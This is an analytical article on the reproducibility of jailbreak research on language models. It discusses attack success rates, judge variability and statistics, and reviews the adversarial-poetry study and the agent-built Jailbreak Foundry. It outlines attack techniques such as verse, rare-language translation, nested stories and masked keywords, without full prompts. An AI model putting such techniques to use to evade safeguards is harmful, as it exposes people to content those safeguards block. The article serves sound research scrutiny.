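# Why jailbreak and defence research on language models is hard to reproduce

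## What is needed to repeat a jailbreak experiment

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that replies to what a user types, called the prompt. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and some add filters that screen prompts and replies. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that these safeguards are meant to prevent. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT was released, and researchers now write them to find weaknesses in models and build defences. Papers on jailbreaks and defences usually report their results as the attack success rate (ASR), which is the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that counts as harmful. Other researchers often cannot check this figure, partly because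 they lack the materials used to produce it and partly because papers measure it in different ways.

### The parts of an experiment

Experimenters start with a set of harmful requests. An attack turns each request into a prompt, for instance by rephrasing it, translating it or adding text. The experimenters send the prompts to a target model and collect its responses. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, then decides whether each response counts as a successful jailbreak.

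AdvBench is a common source of requests for jailbreak experiments. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) compiled it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* as a list of 500 harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and discrimination. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 520 prompts in the dataset and found that 24 of them were requests for bomb-making instructions. AdvBench is still widely used despite such flaws. For example, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that rebuilds published attacks, uses it for its standard comparisons.

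*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. G is the harmful goal, LLM(P) is the target model's response to P, and JUDGE returns True when that response achieves G. P can be any sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) of any length, so it need not look like ordinary language. Because the definition includes the judge, whether a prompt counts as a jailbreak can depend on which judge is used.

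The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of the n goals G₁ to Gₙ for which JUDGE(LLM(Pᵢ), Gᵢ) = True, where Pᵢ is the one prompt used for goal Gᵢ.

An attack's success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on how many tries it gets at each goal, because many attacks make several and count the goal as met if any try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 1%, where ninety tries raise the chance of success to about 60%, although each try is no more effective. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found unequal numbers of tries in a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The attack with an ASR of 89% had drawn 392 responses per request and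 kept the best, while the attack with an ASR of 31% had drawn only one.

### What fixes the number

To reproduce an attack success rate (ASR), a second team needs to know exactly which model the first team tested. A name like GPT-4 is not specific enough, because GPT-4 is a hosted model. It runs on the company's servers, outsiders reach it through a programming interface (API), and the company can change which model the name refers to. The second team therefore needs to know the snapshot, which is one dated version, such as gpt-4-0613. Open-weight models mostly avoid this problem, since anyone can download the trained parameters, store them and run the same model years later.

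The team also needs the system prompt, which is the standing text an operator places before the user's words, and the sampling settings, which control how the model picks each next token. The best-known setting is temperature. At zero, the model picks the most likely token each time, and at higher values its responses vary more between runs.

| If this is missing | A second team can still check |
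|---|---|
| Requests | Whether the attack works on requests of the team's own choosing. The two ASRs then describe different tests. |
| Final prompts | Whether the attack code, if public, produces new prompts that succeed about as often. The original prompts stay untested. |
| Attack code and settings | Whether the published prompts work. How easily the method finds such prompts, and at what cost, stays unknown. |
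| Model snapshot | Whether the attack works on the version now on offer. A lower ASR may reflect a change in the model. |
| System prompt | Whether the attack works under a default or guessed system prompt. |
| Sampling settings | How the ASR varies over a range of plausible settings. |
| Judge | What ASR another judge gives, on the original responses if the authors saved and published them. |

Of these items, the judge has produced some of the widest recorded gaps in ASR. Nguyen's team ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models on 50 AdvBench requests and applied three judging procedures to the responses. One family of attacks translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. Its mean ASR was 96.0% (144 of 150 cases) under a rule that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% (4 of 150) under a language model that also scored how specific and convincing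 the answer was. The researchers read 50 responses from one target and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

Souly and colleagues had a similar problem two years earlier. Another team had reported that translating prompts into Scots Gaelic achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried the attack, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

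According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, studies define a successful jailbreak differently: some require only that the model does not explicitly refuse, others that it makes a substantive attempt at an answer, and others that its response fulfils the hazardous purpose of the request. The benchmark's developers could not reproduce some published attack success rates, and they give these differing definitions as one reason.

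Judges also misclassify responses, and their errors may not cancel out. If the true success rate is α, and a judge correctly labels a share TPR of the successes but wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures, it will on average report a success rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with α = 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so it reports 46%. Readers cannot rule out such a false difference if a paper gives only the judge's overall accuracy. That accuracy may also be low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested model judges on responses to attacks and found that many were close to random guessing for some target models.

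A language model used as a judge has its own sampling settings. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) imagine ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. If the judge labels the borderline ones almost at random, the ASR can range from 70% to 100% with no change in the attack or the responses. In their experiments, the verdicts stopped varying once they set the judge's temperature to zero, but they used only ten test prompts, so one changed verdict moved an ASR by ten points.

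The target model's sampling settings seem to matter most in combination with repeated tries. Chouldechova's group sampled Llama 2 models under 49 settings. With one response per request, the ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. With the best of 49 responses, it climbed as the temperature rose, because a higher temperature gave more requests a small chance of success, and many of those requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Nguyen's team found that repeated tries can produce harmful answers even without an attack. Llama 2 complied with none of their 50 unmodified requests when asked once. When asked each request 100 times, at the default temperature of the software they used, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them by the stricter judge, and to about 42% by an informal reading. These models are small and old, and the figures are weak evidence about current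 ones, but they show that an ASR is close to meaningless without a stated number of tries.

Researchers can also choose among attack settings. An attack often has several variants, and a paper may report only the most successful one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue that papers should report the attack success rate (ASR) of every variant along with the mean, since anyone who reports the best result must already have the others. Chouldechova's group found that the papers they reviewed often defined ASR ambiguously, and that the released code often lacked the step that computes it.

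### Reproduction and replication

Researchers call the materials behind a result its artifacts: prompts, responses, code, settings and labels. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) labels papers whose results others have checked. Its scheme, *Artifact Review and Badging*, distinguishes reproduction, in which an independent group obtains the result again using the original authors' artifacts, from replication, in which the group builds its own. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains that ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, so older papers may use them the other way round.

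Reproducing a jailbreak experiment might mean sending the published prompts to the same model snapshot and applying the same judge, while replicating it might mean writing the attack from scratch using the paper's description. In practice, a team often has some of the original materials and rebuilds the rest.

The distinction between reproduction and replication matters most when the attempt fails. If a reproduction fails, the likely causes are an error in the original number or a change in the setup since then. If a replication fails, the second team may also have built the attack badly, and it has no good way to check without the original code. But a successful replication is stronger evidence than a successful reproduction, because errors in the original code or labels cannot carry over into it.

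### How far two runs can differ by chance

Even a second team that has every artifact may not get exactly the same success rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error of a success rate s on n questions is then √(s(1 − s)/n). If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 10 points, so the reported 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 50% and 70%.

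If another team tests the same attack on 100 requests of its own, each result has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.9²) = 6.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 13.6 points. Two independent runs can therefore differ by about 14 points through chance alone, and one pair in twenty will differ by more. With 50 requests each, the margin grows to about 19 points.

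More often the second team reuses the original requests, so the runs are paired. A request that was hard in one run will tend to be hard in the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between the runs. Miller accounts for this by subtracting a term that depends on the correlation between the two sets of outcomes, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to more than two models. If the correlation is 0.5, which in this example means that the runs disagree on about 24 of the 100 requests, the standard error of the difference falls from 6.9 to 4.9 points and the margin from 14 to about 10. If the prompts are identical and neither the model nor the judge has any randomness, the runs should agree on every request, and even one disagreement shows that something in the setup has changed.

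But the second team can use the paired calculation only if it has the original outcome for each request. If the original team published only the total, the second team has to use the wider margin.

All of this assumes that the requests are independent, but AdvBench contains two dozen that are nearly identical. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On one reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times the naive estimate once this grouping was taken into account.

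A ten-point gap between two attack success rates, each measured on 100 separate requests, is weak evidence of a real difference. A gap like the one between 96.0% and 2.7% is too large to be due to chance.

### Why the materials are missing

In April 2024, Chao and colleagues wrote that many jailbreak results could not be reproduced because researchers had withheld their prompts, had not released their code, or had tested a hosted model that its provider kept changing. Their remedy was a public archive of prompts and responses.

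Some obstacles are easier to remove than others. Authors who withheld prompts or code can still release them years later. But if a company retires a snapshot, nobody outside the company can bring it back, and even while the snapshot is available, its responses may vary somewhat between identical runs. The obstacles also compound. If the prompts are secret, a second team can still generate and test new ones, as long as the code is public and the target is an open-weight model. But if the target was a hosted model that no longer exists, the team has only the paper to go on.

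Early researchers withheld their prompts mainly out of concern about misuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 attack methods on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It left out the exact prompts for the strongest attacks and described in general terms how they worked, to make misuse harder while the companies dealt with the weaknesses. The researchers also collected the data for each model within six days to limit the effect of model updates.

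Zou and colleagues did not print their full prompts, but they released the code that generates them because they thought the method was straightforward and any determined team would have found it. They had also warned the companies before publication, and expected this to stop the examples in the paper from working. If the examples do stop working, publishing the old prompts is less risky, but nobody can use them to reproduce the original result on the hosted model.

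## Withheld prompts: the adversarial poetry study

In November 2025, researchers at Icaro Lab, a group linked to the company DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome, reported that most leading language models would answer harmful requests rewritten as poems. According to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), the result surprised the researchers, and it was not entirely clear why the poems worked. The team published an outline of its method and detailed tables of results, but withheld the poems.

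### The two experiments

For the first experiment, the team wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request in figurative language. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six about cyberattacks, three about manipulating people, and three about the loss of human control over AI systems. The team sent each poem to 25 models from nine companies as a single message with no follow-up. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 62% and ranged from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

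That average covers 500 pairs of poem and model, but only 20 poems. The most successful poems worked on 84% of the models and the least successful on 24%. By Miller's method, this spread gives a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 69%. The interval for any one model is much wider. Grok 4's 35%, or seven poems out of 20, is compatible with a true rate between 14% and 56%. Miller's method also assumes a random sample, but the team may have written more poems and kept the best, since the heading of the results table labels these the "Top 20". The table also has no column for the same requests in prose, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 62% is due to the verse.

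The second experiment does have a prose comparison. The team took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons consortium's safety benchmark, and had the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite them as verse. The mean ASR across the 25 models rose from 8.08% for the prose to 43.07% for the verse. The increase was 62 points for DeepSeek's models but only three for Anthropic's. One Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer harmful answers to the verse (0.60%) than to the prose (2.27%). With 1,200 prompts, the margin of error for a single model is under three points, so chance cannot explain the larger increases.

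Three open-weight models judged the responses. People checked a sample of 600 responses, giving them 2,100 labels in total. If each model answered every prompt once in each form, there were about 60,000 responses, and the sample covered about 1%.

All three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, answered it and judged the answers. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, objected that using language models as both writers and judges risks "algorithmic circularity". For example, a judge model might read a vague reply to a poem as more harmful than a person would. The human labels are the main protection against such errors, but nobody outside the lab can repeat the labelling without the responses.

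The researchers considered their judging conservative, partly because their attack success rate for prose prompts, about 8%, was well below the 20% MLCommons reported for its benchmark. But MLCommons used its own evaluator, which the researchers acknowledged might apply different criteria. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how strict the judges were, and it does not show whether they applied the same standard to replies to verse and replies to prose.

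### What a second team could rebuild

| Material | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| The 20 hand-written poems | Their subjects, the ASR of each, and one harmless stand-in about baking a cake |
| The 1,200 prose prompts | The text, which MLCommons licenses for reuse |
| The 1,200 verse versions | ASRs by model, company and type of hazard |
| The rewriting instruction | The wording as printed in May 2026, with the example poems cut short |
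| The target models | Their names, in most cases without a dated snapshot |
| The judges | The names of the three models and the criteria for a harmful response |
| The responses | No public data set |

The 43% result from the larger experiment depends on withheld material almost as much as the 62% result does, even though the prose prompts are public and anyone can download DeepSeek-R1. The rewriting instruction included five of the secret poems as examples of style. A second team would have to write its own examples, and DeepSeek-R1 would imitate those instead.

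The lab later printed the instruction in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why the poems work. The paper gives only the opening lines of the example poems. It shows four examples rather than five, so the instruction may have changed between the two studies.

The choice of examples could matter considerably. Sorokoletova's team took 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts and added or removed one poetic feature at a time. Removing rhyme turned five of the 30 poems from successes into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned seven refusals into harmful answers, but the researchers traced those seven to changes in vocabulary needed to make the rhymes. No single poetic device proved necessary or sufficient, but putting explicit harmful terms back into the poems changed the outcomes. If the effect depends this much on wording, two sets of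 example poems could produce quite different ASRs, and a team that obtained 20% instead of 43% could not tell why.

The withheld poems matter most for the models with the strongest safeguards. Anthropic's three models had a mean ASR of 30% on the hand-written poems and about 5% on the automatic ones. For OpenAI's five models, the figures were 26% and 9%. The two experiments used different requests, which may explain some of this gap. Still, readers judging whether poetry is a serious problem for these companies have to rely mainly on the 20 hand-written poems, which outsiders cannot examine.

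### Inconsistencies in the paper

The first version of the paper put the increase from prose to verse at "up to 18 times" in one place and "up to three times" in another. Only the result for Qwen3-Max supports the larger figure. It rose from 2.93% to 55.44%, a factor of 18.9, while the average across all 25 models rose by a factor of 5.3. "Up to three times" is wrong, because 19 of the 25 models exceeded it. The larger figure has become the standard description of the result, and Sorokoletova and colleagues repeat it in their introduction without mentioning the average.

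The first version also had the word "placeholder" where the judges' names belonged, so a second team could not have used the same judges. The lab named them in January 2026, in a paper on a related attack. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) list GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and state that they followed the earlier study's procedure.

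The text of the poetry paper also differs from its tables. Anthropic's models have an ASR of 45% to 55% on the hand-written poems in the text, but the figures for the three models in the table are 45%, 35% and 10%. MLCommons's own jailbreaks raise the ASR from about 10% to 20% in the text, but from 20.11% to 39.93% in the table. This second error affects the argument because the researchers use the comparison to claim that poetry works much better than existing jailbreaks. In the table, poetry still raises the ASR more (35 points against 20), but the ASRs after the attack are close, at 43% for poetry and 40% for MLCommons's jailbreaks.

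These errors do not overturn the main result, since the ASRs of the 25 models on the hand-written poems average 62%. Readers could find the errors only because the paper includes the tables. They cannot check the labels for similar errors, because the tables give totals by poem and by model, not the 500 individual verdicts.

### The lab's reasons and the objections

The lab states its policy most fully in the January paper. That statement covers the prompts and outputs of the new attack and does not mention the poems separately. Bisconti and colleagues write that they will not release this material because it is harmful, and that fully describing the attack would make hazardous behaviour easy to replicate. They consider the published information enough for "qualified professionals to reproduce the methodological setup". Researchers with a legitimate scientific interest can ask for more, and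 the lab will decide case by case, "solely at our discretion".

A researcher who rebuilds the setup can replicate the study with new prompts, but needs the lab's permission to reproduce the original numbers. A critic of the study would therefore have to ask its authors for the prompts needed to check it. The statement gives no criteria for who qualifies, no deadline for an answer and no way to appeal. MLCommons also withholds prompts, but has arranged for reviewers to see them.

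The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the secrecy soon after the poetry paper appeared. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (2025), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, he noted that the researchers cited security as their reason for withholding the poems, but wrote: "They should release their data." He did not elaborate. On 7 December he added a link to what he called a rebuttal of the paper. One reader commented under the post that most of the authors were associated with DexAI, which sells services for ethical AI and so had a commercial interest in the result. Such an interest is a reason to want an independent check, though it does not make the result false.

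The lab's own account weakens the case for secrecy. Piercosma Bisconti, the lead author, described poetry as a serious weakness, and eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reported that anyone able to write a few stanzas could exploit it. If so, withholding the original poems does little to stop attackers but prevents researchers from checking the 62% figure. Zou and colleagues made a similar argument when they released their attack code in 2023.

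A better argument for withholding the poems is that the lab could not assume they would stop working. Many of the 25 models are open-weight, and a company cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a poem that defeats one of them today will keep defeating it. Companies can change the hosted models, but the lab had little sign that they would. According to eWeek, the researchers alerted all the companies before publication, and Bisconti said that only Anthropic had responded, to say it was reviewing the findings.

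This argument applies to the poems and to harmful responses, but much less to the rest of the data. A table of the 500 verdicts would not reveal any attack, and it would let others compare the models on the same poems. The lab could also publish the models' refusals. The lab has not withheld every example, since Sorokoletova and colleagues print a poetic request about a cyberattack and show how the model's response changes as they alter the wording.

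### What later work confirms

Three later papers might seem to support the original findings. One is a December 2025 essay by Queiroz, of the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Brazil. It contains no experiment and so adds no evidence about whether the attack works, though its title could lead a reader to count it as a second study. Queiroz repeats the 62% and 43% figures and accepts that they reveal an important weakness, but notes that the effect still lacks independent replication. The essay criticises the lab for withholding the poems and for not separating the effects of metre, rhyme and other features. It also complains, unfairly, that results by model and risk category are missing, when the original paper's tables have both. Queiroz then proposes tests in Portuguese, where the metre of a line can be ambiguous and varied traditions of sung and improvised verse might affect models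 differently.

The January paper by Bisconti and colleagues, all nine of whom had worked on the poetry study, does report an experiment, but it used stories instead of poems. They hid harmful requests in 40 short stories and tested them on the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro, with a mean attack success rate of 71.3%. This supports the broader idea that models trained to refuse plain requests can fail to refuse the same requests in literary form.

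In the text, 71.3% is the average for all 40 stories, but the headings of several tables attribute the same figure to the ten best-performing prompts. If the headings are right, the figure covers only prompts picked after the fact for their success, and the average for all 40 would be lower. Readers cannot tell which is correct without the outcomes for each story.

The May 2026 study by Sorokoletova and colleagues comes closest to repeating the second poetry experiment. The team ran 1,197 prose prompts from AILuminate and 1,200 verse versions on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model that was not among the original 25. The ASR was 10.44% for prose (125 prompts) and 46.92% for verse (563 prompts), a gap far too large to be chance with this many prompts. People checked the judges' labels for every output, a clear improvement on the first study, in which they checked a sample of 600.

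But eight of the nine authors also wrote the original paper, and they again used DeepSeek-R1 to write the verse and the same three models as judges. The paper does not establish whether the verse prompts were new or reused from November. Either way, if DeepSeek-R1 tends to change the meaning of a request when turning it into verse, both studies have that flaw.

The result also cannot confirm the 43.07%, which was an average over other models. The closest comparison is with Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, whose ASR rose from 9.67% for prose to 69.05% for verse in the first study. The two models have nearly the same ASR for prose but differ by 22 points for verse. This gap may come from the difference in size or from the setup. In the May study, the researchers turned off the model's reasoning mode and recorded its internal activity over only 50 generated tokens, a few lines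 of text. They do not make clear whether the judges saw longer responses. If the judges did not, some answers that would have become harmful later may have been judged safe.

The May paper also has a much smaller result that points the other way. Before the main experiment, the researchers calibrated their methods on 20 pairs of poems and prose prompts, labelling the responses by hand. Seven of the 20 poems and six of the 20 prose prompts produced harmful answers. The number of poems and the four risk areas match those of the original hand-written set, but the paper does not say that the poems are the same. If they are, poems that averaged 62% across the original models reached only 35% here, barely above the 30% for prose. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the difference between verse and prose is nearly 30 points if the two sets are treated as independent, so the test could have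 missed a substantial effect.

The evidence that verse can raise the ASR is therefore fairly good, though these experiments all come from one lab. The original figures have much less support. The most direct way to check them would be to send the 20 poems to the open-weight models from the November list, which should give nearly the same answers if the settings match. An outside team could do this without waiting for any company, but it would first need the poems from Icaro Lab.

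## Missing code: rebuilding 30 published attacks

The poetry researchers withheld their prompts. Other researchers describe an attack in detail but never release its code, and even published code may need repair. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) covered 31 public test suites for language-model safety and found that only 39% of their repositories ran without modification. A team that wants to check an attack may therefore have to rebuild the program from the paper.

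Researchers at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University built *Jailbreak Foundry*, a system that uses AI agents to rebuild published attacks. It appeared in February 2026, and they presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agents rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers. They had usable official code for 22 of the attacks and only the paper for the other eight. Even when they had official code, they wrote a new program instead of running the original.

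### How the agents rebuild an attack

Three language models rebuild each attack. The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the whole paper, including the appendices, where authors often print their prompts. It also reads any official code the paper links to. It then writes a plan that lists each step of the attack, the exact wording of every prompt template, the default value of every setting and the attack's stopping conditions. The coder (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) turns the plan into a program and runs it on at least one request to check that it does not crash. The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it, and sends back a list of deviations. The coder fixes these and the auditor checks again, until the auditor finds none or they reach a fixed limit on rounds. The process took 28 minutes per attack on average.

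A shared framework handles the steps the attacks have in common, such as sending prompts to models, recording responses and applying a judge, so the agents have fairly little code to write. In the official repository for DeepInception, an attack that hides requests in nested stories, 18 of the 536 lines of code implemented the attack.

The plan is the weak point because a mistake in it can survive every later check. The team instructs the coder and the auditor not to read the paper, and tells the auditor to accept a program that follows the plan even where it differs from the paper. In the team's tests of GTA, a complicated attack that draws the target model into a game-theory scenario over several turns, a bad plan lowered the ASR far more than having no plan. The rebuilt attack had an ASR of 100% with the usual planner, 94% with no planner and 46% with another model (Kimi K2.5) as the planner.

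### Matching the published settings

Papers usually report several ASRs, for different models and settings. The team picked one per attack, usually the one for the newest GPT model in the main results table. It then ran the rebuilt attack with the same request set, target model, attack settings and judge, as far as possible, and subtracted the published ASR from its own.

The match was not exact. The papers on three attacks (AIM, TRIAL and HILL) had relied on human judges, while the team used GPT-4o, so a difference in ASR for these attacks could come from the change of judge. The team also lists most of its targets as GPT-4 or GPT-4o without naming a snapshot, so some rebuilt attacks may have been tested on a later version of the model than the originals were.

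The results table does not give the number of requests behind each ASR. Seven of the attacks use JailbreakBench's set of 100 requests, and their published ASRs are all whole percentages. Five of the seven rebuilt ASRs are not, so they cannot have been calculated from one verdict for each of the 100 requests. An ASR of 78.1%, for example, could mean 25 successes out of 32, with a margin of error of about 14 points, or 75 out of 96, with a margin of about 8. Some requests may be missing because the framework drops a request from the calculation when a call to a model fails.

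### How close the rebuilt attacks came

On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, and the team presents this as evidence of high fidelity. But this is a signed mean, in which attacks that score too high cancel out attacks that score too low. If one attack overshoots by 20 points and another undershoots by 20, their mean difference is zero, although neither result matches the original. The individual differences ran from −16 to +20 points. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published ASR, six missed by between five and ten points, and these six missed by more:

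| Attack | Official code | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | Yes | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | Yes | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | Yes | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | Yes | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | No | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | Yes | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

The mean absolute difference, which ignores the sign, is a better measure of the typical gap, at 5.9 points. Averaging the differences printed in the paper gives 5.7, because three of them do not match the ASRs beside them: QueryAttack should be +1.8 instead of +1.2, RTS-Attack −4.2 instead of −2.2, and TrojFill −9.5 instead of −6.3. The signed mean of +0.26 is correct.

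Chance probably explains some of the typical gap between the rebuilt and published ASRs. If every ASR came from 50 independent requests, two runs of an identical attack would differ by about five points on average at these success rates. The real request counts are unclear, but the smaller gaps are not evidence that the attacks were rebuilt incorrectly.

Half of the attacks had a published ASR above 90%, and our rebuilt versions of these scored 3.2 points lower on average, while the other half scored 3.7 points higher. An attack published at 96% can rise by at most 4 points but can fall much further. Also, if authors publish their best result, luck probably contributed to it, and a second run is unlikely to be as lucky.

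The gains among the weaker attacks need another explanation. SATA-MLM hides key words in the request and has the model fill them in. The team attributes the attack's gain to stronger retries and other reliability improvements, which left fewer invalid or refused responses. The agents therefore built a better attack than the original, which is useful for testing models but does not confirm the published 68%.

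Two programs can also reach the same ASR in different ways, so the team compared a few rebuilt attacks directly with the originals. For an attack that rewrites requests in the past tense, both versions succeeded on the same two of three requests. The team also scored the code of four other attacks against the official code on eight criteria, such as the prompts, the order of steps and the stopping rule. All four passed, with scores of 12 to 16 out of 16. ReNeLLM scored 13, although its ASR was 13.5 percentage points too high. One recorded discrepancy was a sampling temperature fixed at 0.5 where the original program varied it. The conference slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* describe these checks as targeted and not as proof for all 30 attacks.

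### What the official code adds

The team rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the official code as well, to measure what the code contributes. The mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The gains for individual attacks ranged from about 5 to 48.6 points. They average 20.8 points, one point more than the team reports, so at least one of the published figures is slightly off.

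In the table below, the figures for the text alone come from subtracting each gain from the ASR in the main results.

| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt from text alone | Rebuilt with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

The code mostly supplied small choices that the papers left out: default settings, the number of retries, and how the program formats messages and passes output from one step to the next. Longer descriptions of the roles given to the model and strict rules for the layout of its answers also helped. EquaCode, which wraps a request in equations and unfinished code, consists largely of a fixed template, so the paper contained nearly everything the agents needed. GTA has many parts that must work together over several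 turns, and without the code it lost almost half its success rate.

Using the code raised the ASR of all five rebuilt attacks, but four of them were closer to their published ASR when built from the text alone. Only GTA was closer with the code, by a very large margin. This is partly because the team picked some of the five for having overshot their published ASR the most in the main comparison.

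The tests with other agents support this. The team rebuilt ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it in a harmless-looking task, with five other arrangements of agents. Each used a different model or left out the planner or the auditor. The ASRs ranged from 54% to 66%, all closer to the published 58.9% than the standard arrangement's 72.4% was. The team treats these lower ASRs as losses in performance, as would a tester who wants the strongest possible attack. But for someone checking a published number, an ASR 13.5 points too high is as inaccurate as one 13.5 points too low.

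Of the 30 attacks, the eight rebuilt from text alone missed the published ASR by 5.2 points on average, and the 22 rebuilt with code missed it by 6.2. The errors differed more in direction than in size, with the text-only attacks averaging 4.5 points below the published ASR and those with code 2.0 points above. This comparison is weaker than the five-attack test because the two groups contain different attacks, and those without code may have been simpler to rebuild.

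### Repairs in one direction

When a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below the published ASR, the team gave it to another agent, Claude Code, which looked for the cause and patched the program. Six attacks were repaired this way, and five improved. The team reports that their mean shortfall shrank from 16.2 to 7.6 points, although the final ASRs in its main table give 5.7.

Attacks that scored too high got no such review, though four of them exceeded the published ASR by more than 13 points. The repairing agent is asked why the ASR might be lower than the paper's, and the procedure keeps the patched version whenever the ASR does not fall, even if it is now higher than the paper's. The repairs may well have fixed real bugs, but they would have missed any bug that inflated the ASR.

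This one-sided rule affects the headline result. Without the repairs, the signed mean would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below zero instead of 0.26 above it, and the mean absolute difference would have been about 7.5 points.

Having the code was not enough to reproduce ISA, the only attack that did not improve. Its core logic already matched the official version, but its ASR stayed 16 points too low. The team suspects details outside the attack itself, such as message formatting and the default response length limit.

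The choice of papers also limits how far the results apply. The team considered only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and excluded attacks that need access to a model's internal calculations. The team does not say whether the agents tried any other eligible attacks and failed. The slides cite a count of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone, so the 26 papers are a small and probably favourable sample.

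The team also used the 30 working programs to test every attack on the same ten models, with one request set and one judge. The mean ASR against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. An ASR measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the ASR on another. The 0% results are hard to interpret because the team had checked each program against a published figure for only one model. An ASR of 0% on a different model may mean that the model resists the attack, or that the rebuilt program lacks something the attack needs to work on that model.

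### Other rebuilt attacks

*CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 11 attacks on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. The mean absolute difference from the published results was 3.3 points overall, 1.4 for the seven attacks with public code and 6.6 for the four without. Here the attacks with code did come closer to the originals, although the two groups again contain different attacks. The small differences may be partly because many of the targets were open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion, which do not change after release.

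The repair rule in *CIPHER* is also fairer. It applies whether the rebuilt attack's ASR is above or below the published one, forbids changes to the attack's settings that merely bring the two closer, and keeps a new version only if its result is at least as close to the published ASR as the old version's. The rule still uses the published ASR to choose between versions, so the final differences are probably somewhat smaller than a team working without that number would get.

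Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt eight attacks without trying to match the published scores. On the open-weight model Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 32 points. But when they allowed DeepInception five responses per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, DeepInception led by 50 points. If a paper omits such settings, a second team that guesses them wrong could reverse the ranking even if it rebuilds both attacks correctly.

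A study can use the original code and still not test the original result. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, started from the official code for TEMPEST, an attack in which one language model holds several conversations with the target at once and drops the less promising ones. The original paper reported attack success rates of 97% to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Young tested ten other models and obtained rates of 96% to 100% on six and 42% to 78% on the other four.

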